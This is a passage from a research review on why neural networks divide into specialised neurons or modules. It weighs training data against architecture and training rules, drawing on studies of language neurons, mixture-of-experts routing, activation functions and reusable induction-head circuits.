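The MIT researchers think that models divide because separate neurons keep different kinds of reasoning from interfering with each other, not because the training text divides. A single text can combine several kinds of reasoning. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to eliminate suspects, infer motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through a window. If the same neurons handled all of this, the signals could interfere with each other, and learning about motives could damage what the model had learned about bullets.

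Dorrell and colleagues' theory also favours separate neurons when the data combine variables freely, but unlike the interference explanation, it relies on a penalty on energy use.

If token differences explain why two domains are separate inside a model, the domains should become less separate as their texts become more alike. If interference explains it, they should stay separate when the same passages require both domains, and might even become more so. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* proposes interference as an interpretation of its results but does not test it by changing the training data.

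### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies divide up the model's abilities differently. Biology and history questions both require the model to recall a fact and choose an answer, so they could use many of the same neurons even in a model with separate neurons for arithmetic and social reasoning. This explains some of the disagreement, but the claim that only differences in tokens separate neurons still conflicts with the MIT study, which found partly separate neurons for physical and social reasoning tasks even though both are in English.

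School subjects can be separable too. Pochinkov and colleagues repeated their procedure with neurons for physics, chemistry and biology, again removing enough to lower accuracy on the chosen subject by about a fifth. The table gives the model's accuracy at predicting text on each subject, as a percentage of its original accuracy.

| Text | Physics neurons removed | Chemistry neurons removed | Biology neurons removed |
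|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 79 | 98 | 98 |
| Chemistry | 96 | 79 | 96 |
| Biology | 98 | 100 | 78 |

The figures near 79 follow from the experiment's design, but the high figures elsewhere are a real finding. The effect also appeared on exams. Removing biology neurons cut the college biology score to 75% of its original level and the college physics score to 90%. Removing physics neurons cut college physics to 73% and college biology only to 98%. But removing physics neurons hurt college chemistry about as much as removing chemistry neurons did, so the separation was incomplete. The experiment also lacked a comparison with removing random neurons. Even so, the three sciences separated more cleanly than the four exam groups of Armstrong and colleagues, despite sharing most of their vocabulary.

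Zhou and colleagues found something similar with a measure that combines a neuron's activation with the strength of its output. They used text from five domains (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code) and selected the 6.25% of neurons that scored highest for each. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. These averages include Chinese and code, so they do not show how many neurons mathematics and medicine share.

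The scoring method also affects which neurons a study counts as specialized. Armstrong and colleagues average activation over every token, and most tokens in an exam question are ordinary words. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on ordinary words and 20 on biological terms, and these terms make up a tenth of the tokens in biology questions. Its average is 2.9 in biology and 1 in the other subjects, so its share for biology is only 49%. It would miss the 60% threshold despite responding twenty times as strongly to biological terms. A neuron that responds to Chinese passes more easily because nearly every token in a Chinese text is Chinese. Attribution patching avoids this dilution by comparing two nearly identical prompts, which cancels much of the activity that English text produces in general.

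In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024) compared the two approaches in Llama 2 7B. For each question, they selected neurons, changed their activations, and divided the effect on the correct answer by the effect on questions from unrelated fields. A ratio of 1 means the neurons are not selective.

| Selection method | Six school subjects | Six languages |
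|---|---|---|
| High activation | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Attribution | 2.5 and 1.1 | 6.5 and 2.2 |
| Attribution, with shared neurons filtered out | 4.4 and 5.6 | 41.2 and 36.0 |

Where there are two figures, the first is for boosting the neurons and the second is for suppressing them. Attribution found subject neurons that high activation missed. But much of the selectivity appeared only after Chen and colleagues gave less weight to neurons that recurred across questions and removed the most common ones. Their activation method is also cruder than the share that Armstrong and colleagues used, since it failed even for languages. The comparison partly supports both sides, because subjects have some neurons of their own but languages are far more separable.

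Model size probably explains less. Across the six models in the MIT study, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them showed no clear trend with size. It was 3.5 at 24 billion parameters, 5.9 in one of the 32-billion models and 4.3 at 123 billion. Li and Subramani found task-specific circuits of neurons in much smaller models, including Llama 3.2 3B, which Armstrong and colleagues also used. Armstrong and colleagues report that damage to the target language grew with model size, but their three models come from three different developers, so training data or design could be responsible.

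These results suggest that languages and code have highly separable neurons, while kinds of reasoning and school subjects have partly separable ones that some measures miss. Differences in tokens may well make separation easier, but it also occurs without them.

### Changing the data

Neither of the two main studies retrained a model on different data, so neither can show that the data caused the divisions it found. The divisions could result from differences between languages in grammar, script or tokens, or from the fact that languages usually appear in separate documents.

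Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, isolated the effect of tokens by copying the whole English vocabulary, so that each sentence could appear in either of two versions with the same grammar and meaning but no tokens in common. They trained small models on 1.2 billion tokens, with the two versions in different proportions. They then gave a trained model the same sentence in both versions and calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles.

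With equal amounts of the two versions, the similarity was 0.07. The model learned little from one version that helped with the other, and it performed worse than a model trained on half the data in a single version. With a 90:10 split, the similarity rose to 0.53, and the model predicted the rarer version as well as a model trained only on that version with about twice as much of it. The tokens were equally distinct in both cases, so changing the proportions can make the gradients more similar even when the tokens differ.

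Even with a gradient similarity of 0.07, the two versions may have trained the same neurons. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, yet both change both weights. Testing the premise directly would require comparing how much gradient each neuron receives from each version. The effect of proportions may also not apply to real languages. When Schäfer and colleagues trained models on English and French, the similarity of the gradients barely depended on the proportions.

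In multilingual models, more repetition led to more sharing of concepts between languages, which is evidence against the idea that repetition makes neurons specialise. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed such models through training. Early on, neurons that responded to a concept in one language were only weakly aligned with those for the same concept in another, but the alignment grew much stronger as training continued. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that limited capacity forces models to replace separate representations with shared ones.

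Individual neurons also change roles while the overall division stays fairly stable. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that groups of neurons with similar functions stabilize early in pretraining, before the individual neurons do. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons by importance kept shifting during pretraining, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between successive checkpoints, and then barely changed in post-training. Repeated updates to a fixed set of Chinese neurons would not produce this pattern.

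Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, came closer to testing the argument directly. They trained models of the same design on five languages, varied the share of English from 90% to 20%, and examined the models' internal features. In every 12-layer model, the early and late layers had more language-specific features and the middle layers had more shared ones. A model trained without English showed the same pattern. Smaller models with four layers did not, so depth seems to matter more than the share of English. But every training set contained at least four languages, and the study did not vary subjects or code.

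This layered structure may explain part of the result for languages. Armstrong and colleagues found that Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, where a model prepares to choose its next token. Disabling the Chinese neurons might destroy a model's ability to write Chinese but leave much of its ability to understand it. Loss on Chinese text would rise sharply whether or not the model still understood Chinese.

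Several studies have retrained models with different shares of code or subject matter, but they measured performance, not internal structure. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) started with a mixture of 58% factual documents and 20% code, then increased each. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models, checked them by training small ones, and found that reasoning in ordinary language was best with 15% to 25% code. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30% of the training data and kept the rest fixed. Performance changed detectably with the amount of data for the task on only 14 of 27 tasks. Shared neurons could explain why code helps reasoning in ordinary language, but a model could also learn general habits from code and use them in separate neurons.

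### An experiment to separate the explanations

No published study appears to have changed the share of code or of a subject in the pretraining data and then tested whether the neurons divide differently. The copied vocabulary allows a decisive test with modest resources. Researchers could train models of the same design on texts about two subjects, such as biology and law, under four conditions.

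| Condition | Training documents | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | One subject per document | Shared |
| Tokens match subject | One subject per document | One copy for biology, another for law |
| Tokens ignore subject | One subject per document | Random choice of copy for each document |
| Combined subjects | Many documents require both subjects | Shared |

If differences in tokens are necessary and sufficient for separation, neurons should separate by subject only when each subject has its own tokens. When the choice of tokens is unrelated to subject, neurons should separate by vocabulary instead. If interference causes the separation, biology and law should have separate neurons even in ordinary text, and the separation should persist or grow in documents that require both subjects. Running each condition with a 50:50 and a 90:10 split would show whether proportions matter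 as much for subjects as they did for copies of English.

The models would need the same starting weights, number of tokens and amount of repetition, with about ten random seeds per condition. Researchers would record the gradient that reaches each neuron during training, then score neurons by both activation and attribution and test for double dissociations on new text. When the choice of tokens does not depend on the subject, they could also test the same biology passage in both vocabularies to help separate knowledge of biology from the ability to produce particular tokens.

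Code and mathematics need a separate set of training runs that keep the amount of mathematics fixed and replace some or all of the code with ordinary prose. In a model trained without code, the neurons that respond most selectively to code must have learned to do something else, such as process digits and symbols. If disabling them still made the model much worse at mathematics, training on code could not be the reason that code and mathematics share neurons.

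## Causes of modularity other than the data

The experiment with copied vocabularies would change only the data. Several groups have instead kept the data fixed and changed the network's design or training procedure. If the network's internal structure changes as a result, the data alone did not determine it.

### The activation function

Saha and colleagues trained all their recurrent networks on the same tasks, but ablating neurons separated two of the tasks only in the networks with softplus activations, not in those with tanh. This could be because softplus activations are never negative or because they have no upper limit, and the experiment cannot show which property matters.

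In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) compared the tanh and ReLU activation functions with the sigmoid, which levels off at both ends like tanh but stays between 0 and 1. For each network design, they trained 100 recurrent networks on the same inputs and outputs, to similar performance, and analysed the best 50. The main task was to judge motion or colour, depending on a cue.

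When the researchers plotted neurons by their response patterns, the neurons in the ReLU and sigmoid networks spread along the arms of a cross, while most neurons in the tanh networks fell into one central cluster. Because the sigmoid networks resembled the ReLU networks, whether activations can be negative probably matters more than whether they have an upper limit. This fits the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, in which mixing requires extra energy only if activations cannot be negative. However, the plots show selectivity, which is weaker evidence of modularity than ablation.

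The networks also solved the task differently depending on their activation function. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, neurons that signal the context inhibited the neurons for the irrelevant stimulus. In tanh networks, the context neurons pushed those neurons to the flat upper end of the function, where further input has almost no effect. Tolmachev and Engel inferred these mechanisms by fitting a much smaller network to the activity of each trained one. When they then tested stimuli stronger than any in the training data, a ReLU network began to respond to the irrelevant stimulus, as expected if inhibition of a fixed strength had been suppressing that response.

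Some of the differences in selectivity were already visible before training, when the networks had random weights, and training amplified them. Imposing a rule from biology, that each neuron can either only excite or only inhibit the others, changed selectivity in ReLU and sigmoid networks but not in tanh networks. So the effect of one design choice can depend on another, and the effect of the data may also depend on design.

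Specialised neurons can also form without an activation function at a layer's output. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used the neurons of image models to predict one person's brain activity, then repeated the prediction with only the most useful neurons. As a baseline, they did the same after randomly rotating the activations. In some transformers, a small set of the original neurons predicted brain activity better than an equally small set of rotated ones, so the original neurons were not arbitrary axes.

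In Robinson and Bonner's comparison, the amount of specialisation varied with the training method even when the architecture stayed the same. But the comparison does not isolate the training method, because one method matched images with captions and another used labelled images. Robinson and Bonner think the optimiser may be responsible for specialisation in some layers. Many optimisers keep a running record for each weight, and so treat the neurons' own axes differently from rotated ones.

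### An image classifier with legible neurons

The largest reported effect of design comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier that interpretability researchers used for much of their first work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had a clear meaning, and the usual explanation was superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) gave a different explanation. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained the network with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the training data and model size the same. In the retrained network, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

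Better tools for examining neurons could explain part of such a change, but probably not most of it, because the original architecture still produced messy deep layers when Cammarata retrained it. He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broad categories, such as many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the main problem, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated things into the same neuron.

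If this is right, the training images could have produced interpretable neurons all along, but the old design prevented it. I put less weight on the exact percentage because it depends on a judgement of what counts as "easily interpretable".

Legibility is also different from modularity. A neuron that responds only to cars has a clear meaning, but several functions may depend on it, and ablating it would damage all of them.

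### The dispute over language models

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles", and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of these poles have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that still look mixed came to respond to related features during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

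Many researchers think individual neurons contribute to multiple features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) write in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron does this differently in different contexts. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's.

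In November 2026, Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small blocks of neurons, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

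*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, suggests how both sides could be partly right. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" to the model's output in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron like this appears to mix concepts if judged by the texts that activate it, but not if judged by what it adds to the output. It is still not modular by subject, since ablating it would remove the same contribution from answers about cybersecurity and about the Bible.

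Critics doubt that such findings change much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal computation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone could identify the main job of most neurons and still have little idea how they produce an answer together.

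Language models need many neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

The same study found that a model's design can make its neurons look more selective. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, so they may look selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm did the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

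The results could also depend on the test text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire studies used, and proposes trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Individual neurons also have practical limits, as Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

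The retrained image classifier is more informative about the causes of modularity than any of the language-model results. The language-model figures from 2023 and 2026 come from different models and different tools, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% is weak evidence about the effects of architecture or data.

### Experts that follow topics

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) includes a controlled comparison of two rules for assigning tokens to experts. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses experts for each token separately. *EMO* adds the constraint that the router must choose from a pool of experts shared by all tokens in the same document. The standard and constrained models had the same architecture and were trained on the same trillion tokens. Each had 14 billion parameters and 128 experts, eight of which processed each token.

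The router gives each expert i a probability p_t(i) for each token t. For a document of T tokens, the pool consists of the d experts with the highest average probability,

(1/T) Σ_t p_t(i).

Each token then goes to its most probable experts within that pool. Suppose there are four experts, the pool size is two, and each token uses one expert. A three-token document might have these probabilities:

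| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cell" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "membrane" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| comma | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

A standard router would send the comma to expert 4, along with commas from documents on every other subject. Under the constraint, the pool contains only experts 1 and 2, so the comma goes to expert 2 and helps train the same neurons as "membrane". Over many documents, this makes experts less likely to specialise in punctuation and more likely to specialise in kinds of document.

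Two further details made the method work. Wang and colleagues drew a new pool size at random for each document, because a model trained with one fixed size performed poorly at others. They also balanced the use of experts over a much larger set of documents. Training usually balances it over a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts and so conflicts with keeping them within one pool. Using the larger set removed most of this conflict.

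The researchers then grouped tokens by the experts that processed them. The groups were surface categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles in the standard model, and subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics in the constrained model. They also compared expert use across 24 types of web page. For most pairs of page types, the similarity was above 0.6 in the standard model but below 0.4 in the constrained model, especially in its later layers.

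Wang and colleagues tested whether the experts could work alone by picking the most relevant ones for each exam subject and deleting the rest. The table gives the approximate loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Experts kept | Standard model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 15 | 3 |

With all its experts, the constrained model performed about as well as the standard one. It scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of five sets of tests and 0.4 points higher on the fifth, so the constraint may slightly reduce performance.

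Both models had the same training data, so the training rule caused the difference. The standard model's experts follow surface features of the text, roughly as the argument from tokens would predict. The constrained model's experts separate subjects such as health and politics, which share most of their everyday English vocabulary, so separation doesn't require different tokens.

The data still contributed, because the rule relies on most documents having one main subject. If every document were a random mixture of subjects, the shared pools would not correspond to subjects. Nobody appears to have trained a model on such documents, but it would be a useful control.

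Deleting experts is also a weaker test than a double dissociation. It shows that the model can still do mathematics without most of the other experts, but not that it could still handle other subjects without the mathematics experts. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups of experts, such as those for biomedical knowledge, as a future use of the method.

### Choosing which weights learn

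The shared pools affect both which experts process a token and which experts learn from it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that can restrict the learning alone. Researchers label training examples and choose a mask for each label, usually made of ones and zeros. In its simplest form, the update from an example z is

θ_new = θ − η m(z) ⊙ ∇J(θ; z),

where m(z) is the mask and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A weight whose mask value is zero does not change. In practice, the method usually blocks the gradient at chosen activations without altering their values, so those neurons still help to process the example.

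Suppose a developer uses gradient routing so that texts about viruses update only one half of a layer and all other texts update only the other half. Swapping the two masks would swap which half learns about viruses, even with identical data. Gradient routing therefore imposes the separation that Armstrong and colleagues believe different tokens produce by themselves. It may not confine an ability completely, since the other half could still learn about viruses from texts the developer failed to label.

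### Few connections and few neurons

Another way to encourage modularity is to build a network from parts with few connections between them. Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether this is enough. Their networks had two modules, each given an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to select one of the two digits according to whether their sum was odd or even. The modules could solve this task by each recognising its own digit and sending the other only that digit's parity.

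If p is the share of possible connections between the modules that exist, their structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 when every connection between the modules exists and approaches 0.5 as those connections disappear. Researchers usually consider a network very modular if its Q is above 0.4. When Q is 0.4, about 11% of the connections remain, or roughly 69 of the 625 in each direction between modules of 25 neurons. The modules were still only weakly specialised at that point, and specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections were left. Three measures showed this pattern: retraining a classifier on each module's output, ablating each module, and checking how closely its activity followed each digit.

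Scarce neurons also encouraged specialisation. When both modules received both digits, they divided the work mainly if each was almost too small to recognise both digits alone. This seems to conflict with Riemenschneider and Frank, who suggest that limited capacity makes multilingual models share concepts between languages. The results may differ because sharing saves space only when one computation can serve both purposes. A concept can have the same representation in English and Spanish, but recognising one digit does not identify another, so two small modules do better by dividing the work.

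Béna and Goodman then varied the data by making the two digits agree more often. Strong correlation prevented specialisation, whatever the network's size or number of connections. Dorrell and colleagues, by contrast, found that variables can stay separate despite strong correlation. Béna and Goodman's result could come partly from how they measured specialisation. If the digits usually agree, a classifier can guess one digit from a module that represents only the other. Dorrell and colleagues' measure avoids this problem.

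### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

Training data alone do not guarantee modularity. The softplus and tanh networks learned from the same tasks, and the two mixture-of-experts models learned from the same text, but the networks in each pair differed in modularity.

A cause is necessary if modularity never appears without it. Whether the data are a necessary cause depends on which property of the data and which kind of modularity one means. Different tokens are not necessary, and neither is a complete range of combinations, because the theorem of Dorrell and colleagues allows separate neurons when some corners of that range are missing. Clustered weights don't require data with sub-tasks, since networks that memorised random labels also had clustered weights. However, separate functions probably do require training data that distinguish the functions somehow, since no example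 can separate two variables that always agree.

The evidence is strongest for data as a contributing cause, meaning that changing the data changes modularity when other conditions stay fixed. In small networks, removing corner combinations mixed the neurons much more than removing other examples did. But these networks also had a penalty on energy use and activations that could not be negative. Data and design interact in such cases, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the modularity comes from each.

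The evidence that data contribute is weaker for large language models. When Harrasse and colleagues varied the share of English in multilingual training data, the division between shared and language-specific layers barely changed, while the number of layers made a clear difference. Wang and colleagues changed only the training rule and got a large effect. It is therefore too strong to say that training data determine modularity without also specifying the architecture and training procedure. For example, no one could have predicted from the training text alone which of the two mixture-of-experts models would keep working after losing most of its experts.

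## When the same components are reused across tasks and languages

Several tasks may need the same part of a network. In the what-and-where network, the region neuron can supply both the "where" output and an output for "top row". This is reuse, because the neuron does the same job for both outputs. In the mixed network, neuron A also contributes to two outputs, but this is overlap rather than reuse, because it does so only by storing two different quantities, the region and the position, as one sum.

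Ablation cannot distinguish these cases, because disabling either neuron damages two outputs. Many studies of language models count the neurons that matter for two tasks, which has the same weakness. Better evidence would show that the component computes the same thing in both tasks, for example if a version learned on one task works on the other without relearning.

### Subtasks that several tasks share

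The clearest examples come from *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, in which Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks at once. In one task, the network receives a direction on a circle, stores it through a delay, then responds in that direction. In the "anti" version, it responds in the opposite direction. In other tasks, it sorts directions into categories or responds immediately. An extra input signals which task applies.

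To find out how a network stores a direction, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the inputs do. During the delay, the fixed points form a ring with a place for each direction, and nearby activity settles onto it. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates to a position where the output weights can read it.

The researchers tested whether two tasks use the same ring by gradually replacing one task's input, u₁, with the other's, u₂:

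u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂.

They located the fixed points at 20 values of α. If the points moved smoothly from one task to the other, the tasks shared a "dynamical motif", a pattern of activity that carries out a particular computation. The ring moved smoothly between the memory task and its anti version, and between another pair of tasks that require memory of a direction. But the relevant fixed point jumped between an anti task with a delay and an ordinary task that needs an immediate response. A jump is weaker evidence than a smooth path, because another route between the two inputs might avoid it.

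Disabling clusters of neurons had similarly selective effects. One cluster rotates the ring when it is time to respond, and disabling it harmed only tasks with a delayed response. Disabling the cluster for anti responses hardly changed activity in an ordinary memory task. The paper gives six such examples, all from one network, and two of them involved disabling two neighbouring clusters together. The boundaries between clusters are also partly arbitrary.

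The delayed-response cluster is a module because tasks without a delay do not need it, and it is reused because many tasks with a delay depend on it. A network can therefore be modular and still reuse components, provided that its modules correspond to subtasks rather than whole tasks. Someone who compared only the two memory tasks would find a lot of overlap and might wrongly conclude that the network was not modular. Code neurons that support mathematics could be a similar case, if programs and calculations share a subtask.

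The training tasks also affected how quickly a network could learn a new one, and for the task tested here, having the right subtasks in the training data mattered more than having many tasks. The researchers trained networks on various sets of tasks, froze the weights, and then taught them the anti-memory task by adjusting only the weight from that task's signal to each neuron. Networks that had learned just two tasks, one with an anti response and one with a memory delay, learned it about as quickly as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks whose two tasks did not include an anti response learned more slowly and less reliably.

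A shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing, because networks nearly ten times as large, trained on two tasks without noise, still used shared motifs. However, limited capacity may push multilingual models to share concepts, as Riemenschneider and Frank suggest.

### How a transformer copies

The best-known reusable component in language models is the pair of attention heads that continues "a b c a b" with "c". A previous-token head in an earlier layer stores at each position which token came before it, so the position of "c" records that "b" preceded it. At the final "b", an induction head in a later layer uses this record to attend to "c" and copy it into the prediction.

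Neither step depends on what the tokens mean, so the same pair of heads can complete a surname in a news story, a variable name in a program, or a phrase in Finnish.

In Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the researchers asked when these heads form and what kind of data they need. They gave models a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, and measured how much attention each head paid to the token it should copy. The best head's score rises abruptly early in training. The number of training updates before this happens is approximately

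U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The total number of tokens is U × B × C, and the correlation between the predicted and observed totals was 0.986. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Model size made no significant difference, in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

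This formula leaves out the content of the text, which affected whether the heads formed and how strong they became. Aoyama and colleagues kept B and C fixed and varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens. A larger share made the rise steeper but did not significantly change when it began. When the share was only 30%, no induction heads formed.

### Frequent and reliable repetition

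Two properties of repetition matter separately. Frequency, f, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the same sequence, so that there is something to copy. Reliability, r, is how often the token that followed the first time also follows the second time. The researchers generated text from the word-pair statistics of a web corpus, adjusted f and r, and trained 60 small models. They then fitted the best head's score with

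score = σ(4.299(0.472 ln f + 1.251 ln r + 2.322)),

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.019, so predictions were typically off by about 0.14.

The predicted score reaches one half when r = 0.156 f^−0.378. If a tenth of the tokens repeat an earlier one (f = 0.1), the same continuation must follow about 37% of the time (r = 0.37). If only one in a hundred does, it must follow about 89% of the time. Reliability, r, has the larger coefficient, and its effect was also visible in the experiments. Induction heads formed when f was 0.1 and r was 0.9, but not when f was 0.9 and r was 0.1, even though 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

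This repetition occurs within one sequence, unlike the repeated documents in Olmo 3's training mix, which do not by themselves make any sequence more repetitive.

Even frequent, reliable repetition did not always produce induction heads. In fully artificial data where each token was independent of the one before it, none formed by the main measure, even when f and r were both 0.9, although other measures showed partial copying. Near the boundary, at f = 0.1 and r = 0.3, heads formed only in data that combined dependence between neighbouring tokens, groups of tokens with similar uses, and a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

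### Learning from examples or from memory

Earlier work on data and copying used simpler tasks. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to label images after seeing a few labelled examples. The networks could use those examples (in-context learning) or recall labels stored in their weights. According to Aoyama and colleagues' summary, networks relied more on the examples when similar items came in bursts, items within a class varied more, or class membership changed. These conditions also reduced recall from the weights. Both abilities appeared together only when the labels followed a Zipfian distribution.

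In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. When the training data contained few distinct rules, the models treated each new problem as if it followed one of the rules they had already seen. Once the number of rules passed a threshold, the models could infer new ones.

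In both studies, diverse data made memorised answers less useful and a general procedure more useful. This could explain why diversity encourages reuse, since one procedure can handle many cases. But both studies mainly measured behaviour, and a network could learn from examples without using an induction head.

Chance can also affect when, or whether, a model learns a skill. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models could predict the next number in a short sequence that had begun to repeat. They used five model sizes, with ten random seeds per size. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size learned to do this, but at different times. Some of the smaller models never did.

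The abrupt improvement came from attention. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first saved version of a model that could do the task and inserted them into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the ability.

Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. This seems to contradict the finding that model size does not affect when induction heads form, but the two studies measured different things. Baherwani and colleagues required a correct answer to a particular prompt, while Aoyama and colleagues measured attention, which improved before accuracy did in their models. A head could therefore form at a predictable time while the rest of the network takes a variable amount of time to use it.

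### Moving a circuit from one text to another

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, provide the best evidence that a language model can reuse a circuit after its training text changes. They first trained models with 127 million parameters on English, German, Turkish, sequences of grammatical labels such as "noun" and "verb", or an artificial language of matching brackets. Before training the models on new English text, they discarded the tokenizer and every weight tied to particular tokens, so anything that carried over had to be in the attention heads and blocks of neurons.

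After 10 million words of the new text, the best models that had started with English had 45% lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) than models that had started from random weights. The reduction was 37% for models that had started with Turkish, 35% for German, 20% for grammatical labels and 11% for brackets. Most of the early benefit therefore did not require knowledge of English.

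To find the source of the benefit, the researchers copied parts of the model first trained on English into a randomly initialized model. They also reset those parts of the trained model to random values. The table gives the share of the original advantage that each model had after 30 million words.

| Parts | Copied into a random model | Reset in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, 2 previous-token heads and 4 induction heads | 79% | 6% |
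| First layer and 6 random heads | 37% | 28% |
| First layer only | 14% | 30% |
| The 6 circuit heads without the first layer | 15% | 59% |

The heads need the first layer because its neurons add a constant signal that the previous-token heads use to find the preceding position. The copied parts make up 9.5% of the model, excluding its token weights, so the circuit is not tiny, but random heads from the same layers were much less useful.

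The researchers also built the circuit by hand, using measurements from the trained model but copying none of its weights. This version achieved 102% of the advantage, so the benefit came from the ability to copy, not from traces of English in the weights. This is reuse in the strict sense because the circuit does the same job with tokens it has never processed before.

Training data also affected where the circuit formed. When three runs started with the same random attention heads and neurons but different token weights, tokenizers and data orders, they had no induction heads in common. When the runs started from the English-trained model instead, the average overlap between their sets of induction heads was 0.83, and the heads common to all three had already formed in the English-trained model. If an auditor finds induction heads in the same place in two models, the reason may therefore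 be that the models share some training history.

The advantage is temporary because ordinary models soon form their own induction heads, and after 300 million words it had shrunk to about 1%. Fittschen and colleagues did not transplant the circuit from their German or Turkish models, so lower perplexity is the only evidence for those languages.

The bracket-trained model formed no induction heads, so the model seems to learn something else from brackets. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found that a model can use other attention heads learned from brackets to process English. They trained a model on brackets, identified the half of its heads that mattered most for that language, then trained the model on English and disabled the other half. The model predicted English and judged grammar better than when they kept random halves or the half that had mattered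 less for brackets.

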